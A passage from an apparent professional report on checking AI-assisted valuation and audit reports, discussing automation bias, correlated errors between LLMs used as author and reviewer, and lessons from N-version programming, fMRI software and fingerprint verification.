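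Beck and colleagues also made objecting harder for some participants by requiring them to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Those participants rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Questioning the Ostrey formula takes a reviewer much more effort than typing in a number, because she has to write a query, discuss it with the valuer and perhaps delay the report.

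The registration for Qazi and colleagues' trial, on the clinical trials site MedPath, lists time limits, fatigue and pressure to be efficient among the factors that can worsen automation bias. The trial didn't vary any of them. There is also little direct evidence about what happens when a professional has to review twice as much AI-assisted work.

### Whether experience, training and warnings help

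Experience seems to reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. In the Dratsch study, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller fall than among beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more senior trainees in breast imaging were much less susceptible, although its sample was small.

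Being good with technology may not offer the same protection. In the Greek experiment, teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall. A firm that chooses its keenest AI users to review AI-assisted reports could therefore miss more errors.

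The effect of training is harder to assess. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all been trained to evaluate AI output, and they still did worse when given flawed advice. But the trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

More specific warnings look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

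The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The lights may matter more, because they marked specific recommendations as doubtful, while a general warning applies to every line of a report. However, three other LLMs supplied the ratings behind the lights, so an error that all three missed could have received a green light.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. It also made little difference whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for accountants who work with AI, warns that mandatory checks can become a formality or even strengthen someone's attachment to a mistaken first view.

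### When AI makes professionals more accurate

Many experiments, including some that also found automation bias, have found that AI helps professionals on average. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% after seeing the LLM's answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and only one got worse. The LLM was right much more often than it was wrong, so even physicians who sometimes adopted its wrong answers gained overall.

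Medical trials without planted errors have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which doctors with access made better treatment decisions but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone.

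That last result is a problem for anyone who relies on human review, because a reviewer who is usually less accurate than the model may change right answers as well as wrong ones. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of a JAMA article, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. But someone needs to accept responsibility for a valuation, and the reviewer may know things about the business that the model doesn't.

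The evidence from audit is also partly encouraging. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best. AI is well suited to this task because a longer list of possible frauds is more likely to include the real one, and an auditor can easily discard a poor suggestion. There is less room for error when a reviewer accepts a single figure, such as a discount rate.

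Some auditors trust AI too little. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes an experiment in which highly experienced auditors from major firms in the Netherlands received an audit case that included good advice based partly on an AI system. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skill were more likely to discount the advice than those who had written about their strongest. The researchers think many auditors feel threatened by their firms' emphasis on AI skills and respond defensively.

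Auditors who discounted the AI's advice were more willing to accept aggressive estimates from the company's managers, according to the researchers' account published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026). A firm that only told its reviewers to be suspicious of AI might therefore reduce errors that come from the tool but let through more errors that come from the client.

People can trust AI too little and still rely on it too much in the same task. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also put in less effort themselves when the AI was confident.

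Legal experiments suggest that the kind of tool and the stage of the work also matter. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six tasks with or without AI. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of them, according to AI World (2026). Students whose tool drew on legal sources produced invented material about as often as students without AI, but those who used an early reasoning model produced more of it.

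Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that, in a separate trial with about 100 law students, AI improved the quality of their summaries of legal materials by 50% to 70%. When the students later used AI to revise their own memos, weaker drafts often improved but stronger ones sometimes got worse. A skilled valuer who asks an LLM to polish a finished report should therefore compare the two versions before accepting the changes.

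### What the auditing bodies say

The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2021) argues that technology may reduce some human biases while adding automation bias. The board reasons that a tool uses only the information it receives and has no existing beliefs to confirm or wish to agree with a group, so it could reduce confirmation bias, groupthink and overconfidence in an audit.

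This is a good description of software that recalculates the cost of a company's stock. It fits LLMs less well, because they learn from human writing and their answers can follow the user's wishes, as the 3M expert's prompts showed. The board published its view more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Its example of automation bias is still useful. An auditor notices that a client's system shows much higher lumber costs than last year, and remembers hearing that lumber prices have been falling. But because the client built the system specifically to track costs, the auditor assumes it is right and doesn't investigate. The auditor misses the error despite already having the information needed to catch it.

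The IAASB suggests designing tools so that agreeing takes some thought. For example, when software proposes a materiality threshold, auditors would have to explain why it is appropriate even if they keep it, rather than give an explanation only when they change it. Beck and colleagues' results support this, since people objected less when only an objection created extra work. But auditors could soon start pasting in the same explanation every time.

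In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, chair of its Technology Faculty Board, welcomes the reference to automation bias in the FRC's 2026 guidance but complains that it is "buried in just a single paragraph" on page 35. He argues that AI tools present wrong answers confidently, so auditors need to be equally confident in challenging them.

Clark has a point, although the FRC wrote the guidance mainly for people who manage firms' systems, not for auditors in the field. He notes that the FRC wants firms to deal with misuse of AI output through staff guidance and training. The medical trials suggest that training alone won't be enough, so a longer passage would help most if it covered what else firms should do.

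Firms seem aware of the risk. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and managers at large audit firms. They found that firms were limiting AI tools to narrow tasks, keeping their use optional and training junior staff. Interviews like these record what firms intend, but can't show whether their reviewers catch more errors.

### From short experiments to a long report

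No published experiment seems to have given audit partners or valuers a long AI-assisted report with planted errors and counted how many they found. Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments with auditors in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, but these concern the effect of automation on motivation and on a later task. For now, any conclusion about a partner reviewing a report has to rest on studies of doctors, teachers and online workers doing much shorter tasks.

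Some of the differences suggest that the partner would do worse. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group contained errors, compared with 1.5% of the claims in the Ostrey report, so the physicians had far more chances to become suspicious. They also knew which text came from ChatGPT, whereas a partner may read forty pages under a trusted colleague's name without knowing which paragraphs an LLM wrote.

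Other differences favour the partner, who can question the valuer and take longer than 12 minutes over a problem. The valuer may already have removed some of the AI's errors. A partner also has much more to lose than a participant in an experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the design of the tool.

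One trial in real clinics was more reassuring than the simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot with notes by doctors who didn't. A statistical test could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But nobody had planted errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with bad advice.

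A partner is probably more likely to accept a wrong figure after reading it in a polished draft than after working it out independently, but we can't tell from the experiments how much more likely. The effect should be strongest for claims that are hard to check, such as the choice of formula, and weakest for claims the partner can check against a document in seconds.

Deadlines may make reviewers' mistakes larger without making them much more common. In the pathology experiment, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that faulty AI reduced accuracy among members of the public whether or not they were under time pressure. If partners respond like the pathologists, time pressure might not make them accept a wrong discount rate more often, but the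 resulting valuations could be further off.

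## What happens when author and reviewer rely on the same model

A reviewer who doubts a figure in a draft may ask an AI tool for a second opinion. If the valuer drafted the report with the same tool, or one that makes similar mistakes, the reviewer's tool may accept the draft's errors as correct. How often this happens depends on the author's error rate, the reviewer's error rate and their error correlation, which is how strongly they tend to be wrong on the same claims.

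### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose an LLM drafts a poor version of the Ostrey report, in which 20 of the 200 claims are wrong. The author's error rate, p1, is 10%. A second LLM then judges whether each claim is right, and 40 of its verdicts are mistaken, so the reviewer's error rate, p2, is 20%. In some of these verdicts it accepts a false claim, and in the rest it rejects a true one.

If the two models' errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong on a claim is p1 × p2, or 2%. That is 4 of the 200 claims.

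If their errors are related, the calculation needs an extra term for how much more often they err together than chance would produce. Statisticians call this the covariance. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations multiplied together. An error that occurs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so the covariance is ρ times the two square roots, and the full formula is:

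chance that both are wrong = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

For this report, the square root is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12. The chance that both models are wrong on a claim is therefore 0.02 + 0.12ρ, which comes to 4 + 24ρ of the 200 claims. They can't both be wrong on more than 20 claims, because the author was wrong on only 20. They reach that limit when ρ is about 0.67.

| Error correlation | False claims the reviewer accepts | False claims the reviewer catches | True claims the reviewer rejects | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
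|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 2.7% |
| 0.26 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 6.4% |
| 0.36 | 13 | 7 | 27 | 7.6% |
| 0.67 (the maximum) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 11.1% |

Before the review, each claim had a 10% chance of being wrong. Approval by an independent reviewer would cut that to 2.7%, but at a correlation of 0.36 it only falls to 7.6%. At the maximum correlation, the reviewer catches no errors and rejects 20 true claims, so the accepted claims are slightly less reliable than the report as a whole.

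The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 are only illustrative. They come from an experiment with short true-or-false statements, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for valuations.

The reviewer's accuracy also matters. If the reviewer's error rate (p2) falls to 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, both models are wrong on about 8 claims, compared with 10 when the reviewer has a 20% error rate and the correlation is 0.26. A firm could therefore do better with an accurate reviewer from the same developer than with a less accurate one from a different developer.

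### How often models give the same wrong answer

Two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If the right discount rate is 14%, the valuer's tool might suggest 12% and the reviewer's tool 11%, and the reviewer would at least ask about the gap. If both tools suggest 12%, the error is much harder to notice.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of LLMs. Helm covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and HuggingFace's ranking covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

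On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Developers often build one model from another, or reuse data and training methods. For example, Meta extended one of its Llama models to process images, and the two versions gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

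Models from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A firm would struggle to predict such an overlap because, as the FRC notes in its guidance, suppliers may not disclose their training data.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study doesn't establish why. One likely reason is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on difficult or misleading questions where one wrong answer is especially plausible. Errors in the answer key could add to the effect, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Developers may also be training their models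 on increasingly similar text.

If this pattern holds for expert reports, better tools will leave fewer errors, but author and reviewer will share a larger proportion of those that remain. This is no reason to keep an older model, but a firm shouldn't assume that upgrading both tools has made the check more independent.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. They used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and compared its marks with the official answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Some judges especially overrated models from their own developer. A firm that uses a strong model to check a cheaper model's drafts could therefore overestimate the quality of those drafts.

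### Whether a different model family helps

An obvious precaution is to review the report with a model from a different family (a group of related models, such as Llama or Google's Gemma). In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Anyone can download and examine open-weight models. The models judged statements from five datasets, on subjects such as basic facts, reading comprehension and film reviews.

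The main results come from the numerical activity inside the models rather than their written answers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether a model was treating a statement as true. With one type of probe, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, so choosing another family made the errors less alike.

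However, both models accepted a false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9%) as when they came from the same one (9.8%). With another type of probe, the rates were 8.9% across families and 8.4% within them, so the small benefit of using different families disappeared.

These rates are shares of the false claims, not of all claims. In a report with 20 false claims, two models would both accept about two of them, whether or not the models came from the same family.

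The lower correlation helped so little because about half of the shared errors came from the formula's p1·p2 term, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. Some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were also less accurate than average, which cancelled part of the benefit. When Gorbett and colleagues left those models out, mixed pairs did about one percentage point better with one type of probe and no better with the other.

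Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. A firm would therefore learn more by testing its two chosen models on work like its own than by checking that they come from different companies.

When the researchers took the written answer each model favoured, yes or no, pairs of models both accepted about 30% of the false claims. Much of this came from a general tendency to answer yes. After the researchers adjusted for that tendency, the figure was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the written answers).

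Models' tendency to answer yes can easily mislead reviewers. Two different models may both answer yes to "Is this discount rate reasonable?" even if neither answer is based on anything about pump companies. A reviewer can test for this by asking a model whether the rate is reasonable and then, in a separate conversation, whether it is unreasonable. If the model answers yes both times, at least one answer is wrong.

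Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite statements like these to find shared errors without knowing which statement was true. The method can't catch an error when the model's two answers are consistent, such as when it calls the Ostrey formula suitable and denies that it is unsuitable. After the adjustment for yes answers, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the written answers, depending on the dataset.

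In the experiment, models judged fixed statements separately. In a firm, the reviewer's model would read text that the author's model wrote, and the researchers warn that errors may be more correlated in that case.

### Nine AI judges and about two votes

A firm could also ask many models and accept the majority view. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to a panel of nine LLMs from seven developers. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 people.

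These results do come from written answers, and the average error correlation was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts that into the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information, where k is the size of the panel:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For nine judges, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges soon stops helping, because at this correlation no panel can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 independent votes.

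The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a firm wouldn't usually know in advance which model was best.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models had been independent. A reviewer who saw all nine approve the Ostrey formula would naturally feel very confident, but would have little more evidence than from two approvals.

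Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. Each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The sentences came from a collection designed to study human disagreement, so some of the "errors" were probably reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have been worth between four and six, so people also share errors, but fewer.

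The nine models are older than the best ones available now, and sorting sentences is very different from reviewing a valuation. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on this test, but their remaining mistakes probably would not overlap less, because in Kim and colleagues' study the more accurate models' mistakes overlapped more.

### Why the FRC still recommends AI review

The FRC's guidance takes a more favourable view of using one model to review another. It argues that LLMs differ in their capabilities and biases, so a second model can identify issues the first missed. It adds that even the same LLM can provide "meaningful review" if it is prompted with different priorities and objectives from those it had when it wrote the text. The system could then use the review to improve the output, reject it or send it to a person.

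This advice is compatible with the research. At a correlation of 0.36, the reviewer in the worked example still catches 7 of the 20 false claims, probably at very little cost. That makes an AI review worth having, and its objections can be well worth following up. But 13 of the 165 claims the reviewer accepted are wrong, so a supervisor shouldn't skip a check just because an AI reviewer approved a claim.

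How well a model can catch errors in its own work depends on the source of the error. Some errors are partly random. An LLM may drop a row from a revenue table on one attempt and include it on the next, so repeating the task could expose the omission. For this reason, the FRC recommends having an LLM attempt a task several times and having a person or another LLM choose or combine the results.

Other errors come from what the model learned in training, or from a misleading document that both the author and the reviewer give it. Repeating the task won't remove these errors. If a model has learned to use a formula that assumes endless growth for established, profitable companies, it may propose that formula for Ostrey every time.

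A different prompt could still help by giving the model a different task. When the Ostrey reviewer asks whether the method is standard, the model can correctly answer yes. If she asks it to list every fact in the report that could end the company's cash flow, it is much more likely to mention the licence. But either she has to think of that question or the firm has to build it into the tool.

None of the three studies tested this kind of change. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and told the models to reason step by step, but made each change for all nine judges at once. Rewording and reordering left the panel at about 2.2 votes, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. This is good evidence that rephrasing a question doesn't make models more independent of each other, but we can infer little from it about a reviewer whose instructions differ from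 the author's.

The FRC also suggests checks that don't involve an LLM. Ordinary software can apply fixed rules, such as requiring every figure to fall within a plausible range or every statement to cite a source. A spreadsheet that recalculates £1 million ÷ 0.10 won't repeat an LLM's arithmetic error. But it won't detect that a formula is wrong, and the invented pump study would satisfy a rule that only requires a citation.

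The guidance does not quantify the benefit of a second model. It also recommends human review, because some risk of error will always remain. Its main weakness here is that it calls a check by a different LLM "independent review", which a firm could easily take to mean that the two models' errors are unrelated.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers encountered this problem long before LLMs. In 1978, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several people or teams write separate programs to the same specification. A system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more should fail together only about three times in a million runs.

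Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether failures are independent. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and the researchers then ran all 27 on another million.

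Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The effect could be large even when two programmers had studied on opposite sides of the country. In a million tests, a program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. By chance, they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

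About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed they could compare two angles by their cosines, which fails in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people may get the same parts of a problem wrong because those parts are harder. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

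Something similar could happen in the review of an expert report. A supervisor easily spots an odd mistake, such as the claim that a pump company has 4,000 employees in a village. The mistakes that remain will tend to look natural to the author, the model and the reviewer.

The researchers cautioned that the programs were short, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the experiment covered a single problem. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence, not that it never works. Supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

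Butler and Finelli of NASA later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can't justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail. Experiments can't confirm it at such low failure rates, and the arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) attributes renewed interest in the method to LLMs, which make it easy to write many versions of a program. If one LLM writes every version, though, the versions will probably share more faults than the students' programs did, because the students at least had different teachers and experience.

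### Three brain-imaging packages with one flawed assumption

The students' programs shared faults by coincidence, but three widely used brain-imaging software packages shared a flaw because they relied on similar statistical theory.

Functional MRI, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. A scan contains many thousands of small points, and some will appear active by chance. Researchers often look for clusters of active points and use software to decide whether a cluster is too large to be due to chance. They normally set the software so that at most 5% of studies without a real effect will report one.

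In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) checked whether three leading packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, met that target. They used scans of healthy people at rest because they needed data for which they already knew the right answer. As they had explained in an earlier version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), two random groups of healthy people should show no real difference in brain activity. Any difference the software reported had to be a false positive.

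After 3 million analyses, the researchers found that the packages' usual methods for judging clusters weren't valid. Nichols, one of the three researchers, explained in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that the false positive rate could reach 50% or more, instead of 5%, with a loose threshold for what counts as an active point. A stricter threshold worked much better, though the rate was still usually a little above 5%.

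The main cause was the packages' assumption that the similarity between neighbouring points fades quickly with distance, following a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the similarity extends much further, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the software calculated. AFNI also had a programming bug, but its developers argued in *Clusters 2017* (2017) that the bug mattered less than the assumption AFNI shared with FSL and SPM.

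A reviewer who reanalysed an FSL study in AFNI at the same loose threshold could therefore have confirmed a false result, because the two packages had different developers and different code but shared the same statistical mistake. A reviewer who switched to SPM might have caught the error, because SPM's default threshold was the strict one.

The most useful comparison came from a permutation test, which makes different assumptions. It shuffles people between the groups many times to see how large a cluster chance alone can produce, so it doesn't need to assume a bell-shaped curve. Its false-positive rate was much closer to 5%, although Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) acknowledge in *Cluster failure revisited* that it sometimes failed in analyses of a single group. The equivalent for a valuation would be to compare the formula's £10 million with the prices that buyers paid for similar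 companies with short licences, rather than run the formula again in another tool.

The original article exaggerated the problem, appearing to imply that it affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols called this the one number he regretted, and estimated that roughly 3,500 papers had used the loose threshold. Those papers may still be right if they reported strong effects. Flandin and Friston (2016), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the method fails only with a loose threshold, and that this weakness was already well known.

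Researchers may have spread the errors further because they wanted positive results. A commentary from Stanford describes researchers who did most of their analysis in FSL or SPM but used AFNI's faulty tool for the final correction, where it tended to produce "better results". They could have done this without knowing about the bug. In the same way, a valuer could ask several LLMs for a growth rate and keep the highest, so an accidental error in one model would end up favouring the client.

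### One tool for a whole firm

No study seems to have directly examined what happens to errors when a valuation or audit firm gives all its staff the same LLM, so the following argument is an inference from the evidence on models and software.

Suppose that each year a firm values 40 companies whose main licence will eventually end. Without AI, a valuer has a 10% chance of mistakenly using the endless-growth formula in each report, so about four reports a year are wrong. With a shared AI tool, valuers no longer make this mistake themselves, but each year there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the tool puts the wrong formula into all 40 reports. The average falls to two wrong reports a year, but about once every 20 years all 40 are wrong.

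Reviewers are also less likely to notice an error that appears in every report. When four reports out of 40 use the wrong formula, a reviewer who has read the other 36 has a fair chance of noticing the difference. When all 40 use it, the formula looks like the firm's normal method, and comparing a new report with past ones only makes it seem more acceptable. A lender who relies on many of these reports can't expect the errors to cancel out, since they would all overstate the value.

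A second opinion from another firm may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the rejections weren't necessarily mistakes. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had little chance of finding an employer that ranked them differently. Ostrey's owner could have the same problem if she asked a second valuer whose tool was trained on the same textbooks.

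A shared tool does make errors easier to trace once someone discovers the flaw. The firm can search for every report that used the tool for the same task, much as the trainee in the earlier example could identify all the figures she had copied from the wrong year's accounts. If forty valuers had each made a different mistake, finding one would not help the firm locate the others.

### Opposing experts with the same model

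The same reasoning applies when the experts on both sides of a dispute use the same model, and again there seems to be no direct study. Suppose each expert is wrong on 10% of the points in the case. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong on about 4% (0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09).

That is still a small share, but a court has little reason to investigate a point that both sides accept, as with the 12% discount rate in the earlier example.

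In practice, the correlation could be lower because the experts would give the model different documents, ask it different questions, and add their own knowledge.

Lawyers preparing to question the other side's expert might normally discover a mistake shared by the report's author and reviewer, such as a wrong formula. But if they ask the same model to list the report's weaknesses, it may miss the mistake too.

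## Changing how an individual report is checked

A reviewer who starts from Ostrey's licence agreement instead of the finished report will see the expiry date even if a model left it out. Firms could make this and several other changes to how they check a report, which differ greatly in what they catch and how long they take.

### Forming a view before reading the draft

The reviewer first receives the letter of instruction, the accounts and the main contracts, but not the draft. Before reading the draft, she writes down the discount rate and growth rate she would expect, the method she would use, and anything that could end Ostrey's cash flow. The FRC similarly suggests that reviewers can compare an AI-generated list of audit risks with risks they have identified themselves.

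Forming their own expectations helps reviewers most with judgements and omissions. A reviewer who expects growth of 2% will question 4%, and one who expects a discount rate of 14% will want more than a footnote to explain 12%. It helps little with the 120 facts and figures from the company's records, because a reviewer can't predict what is on an invoice.

The best-known argument for the practice comes from a fingerprint that the FBI misidentified in 2004. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people that March, Spanish police found a print on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database and matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A retired FBI examiner who knew of the match verified it, and the head of the unit agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud,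 as the source of the print.

The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published its investigation in 2006. The unit head admitted that knowing his colleagues' conclusion had biased him, because he thought highly of their skills. He had not had to resolve any dispute between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

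The investigators also found signs that the first examiner had reasoned backwards. He charted 15 features that the blurred print shared with Mayfield's clear one, but five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger. None of those five was among the seven features he had marked before seeing Mayfield's print. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "12%" first may find support for it in market data she would otherwise have considered ambiguous.

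The case is weaker evidence for blind checking than people often suppose. The two prints were unusually similar, and the investigators did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. A court-appointed expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, also agreed with the match. But he later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he seems to have known the FBI's answer too. Nobody tested whether an examiner who didn't know that answer would have reached the same conclusion.

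### What independent fingerprint examiners would catch

A later experiment provides better evidence. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners declared six false matches, and no two examiners made the same error. The researchers concluded that a second examiner who didn't know the first answer would have exposed all six.

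Examiners made the opposite mistake far more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger. On some prints, many examiners made this mistake. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded a true match about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the real figure at 0.85%, which is higher because the examiners' errors were correlated, as AI models' errors are.

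A follow-up, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, estimated that an independent examiner would repeat 19% of false exclusions. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they repeated about 30% of their own false exclusions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting the examination again, with somewhat more from using a different examiner.

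*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a European study of real firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so the study can't show how many of the extra disagreements corrected a mistake.

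These results apply only partly to valuation. Whether two prints come from the same finger has a correct answer, but two honest valuers may choose discount rates of 12% and 13%. The firm should decide in advance how large a gap needs an explanation. Otherwise, reviewers will either argue about every difference or dismiss them all as matters of opinion.

### How an independent view can fail

Writing down a view first doesn't completely protect it from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but still moved towards the AI's figures. In their final estimates, they gave a weight of 0.57 to their own figure and 0.41 to the AI's. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. With the first pair of weights, a reviewer who had written down 14% and then read 12% would settle on roughly 13.2%.

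The FBI now requires examiners to finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see a suspect's print. If they notice something later, they must mark it on a second photograph. A valuation firm could copy this cheaply by keeping the reviewer's first figures on file and asking her to explain any change.

Some evidence suggests that it makes little difference whether the AI's opinion is seen first or second. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians' diagnoses, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 percentage points higher than those who saw it second, which could be due to chance. But the AI improved scores in both groups, so its advice must have been mostly good. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong.

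The reviewer's view is also not independent if she gets it from the valuer's AI tool, or if the valuer chooses which documents she sees. If the valuer never obtained the licence agreement, the reviewer won't see it either, so she should be able to ask Ostrey for documents herself.

The main drawback is the time it takes an experienced person. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the FBI tried to create decoy prints so that verifiers couldn't assume every case was a match, but found this difficult and slow. It now uses blind verification mainly for cases that rest on a single print, where it considers the risk of error highest. A valuation firm could likewise seek independent views only on the few judgements that determine the price.

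### Tracing claims to their sources

To trace a claim, the reviewer opens the original document, finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the sentence in the report. This exposes the invented pump study as soon as she tries to open it. It also catches distortions, such as an AI summary that turns a customer's option to buy pumps into a commitment. If she reads the surrounding clauses, she may also find something the report left out.

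Checking only that a source exists takes much less time, but it would have missed several of the KPMG report's unsupported claims. The reviewer should also go to the original publisher, since other web pages may repeat an invented citation.

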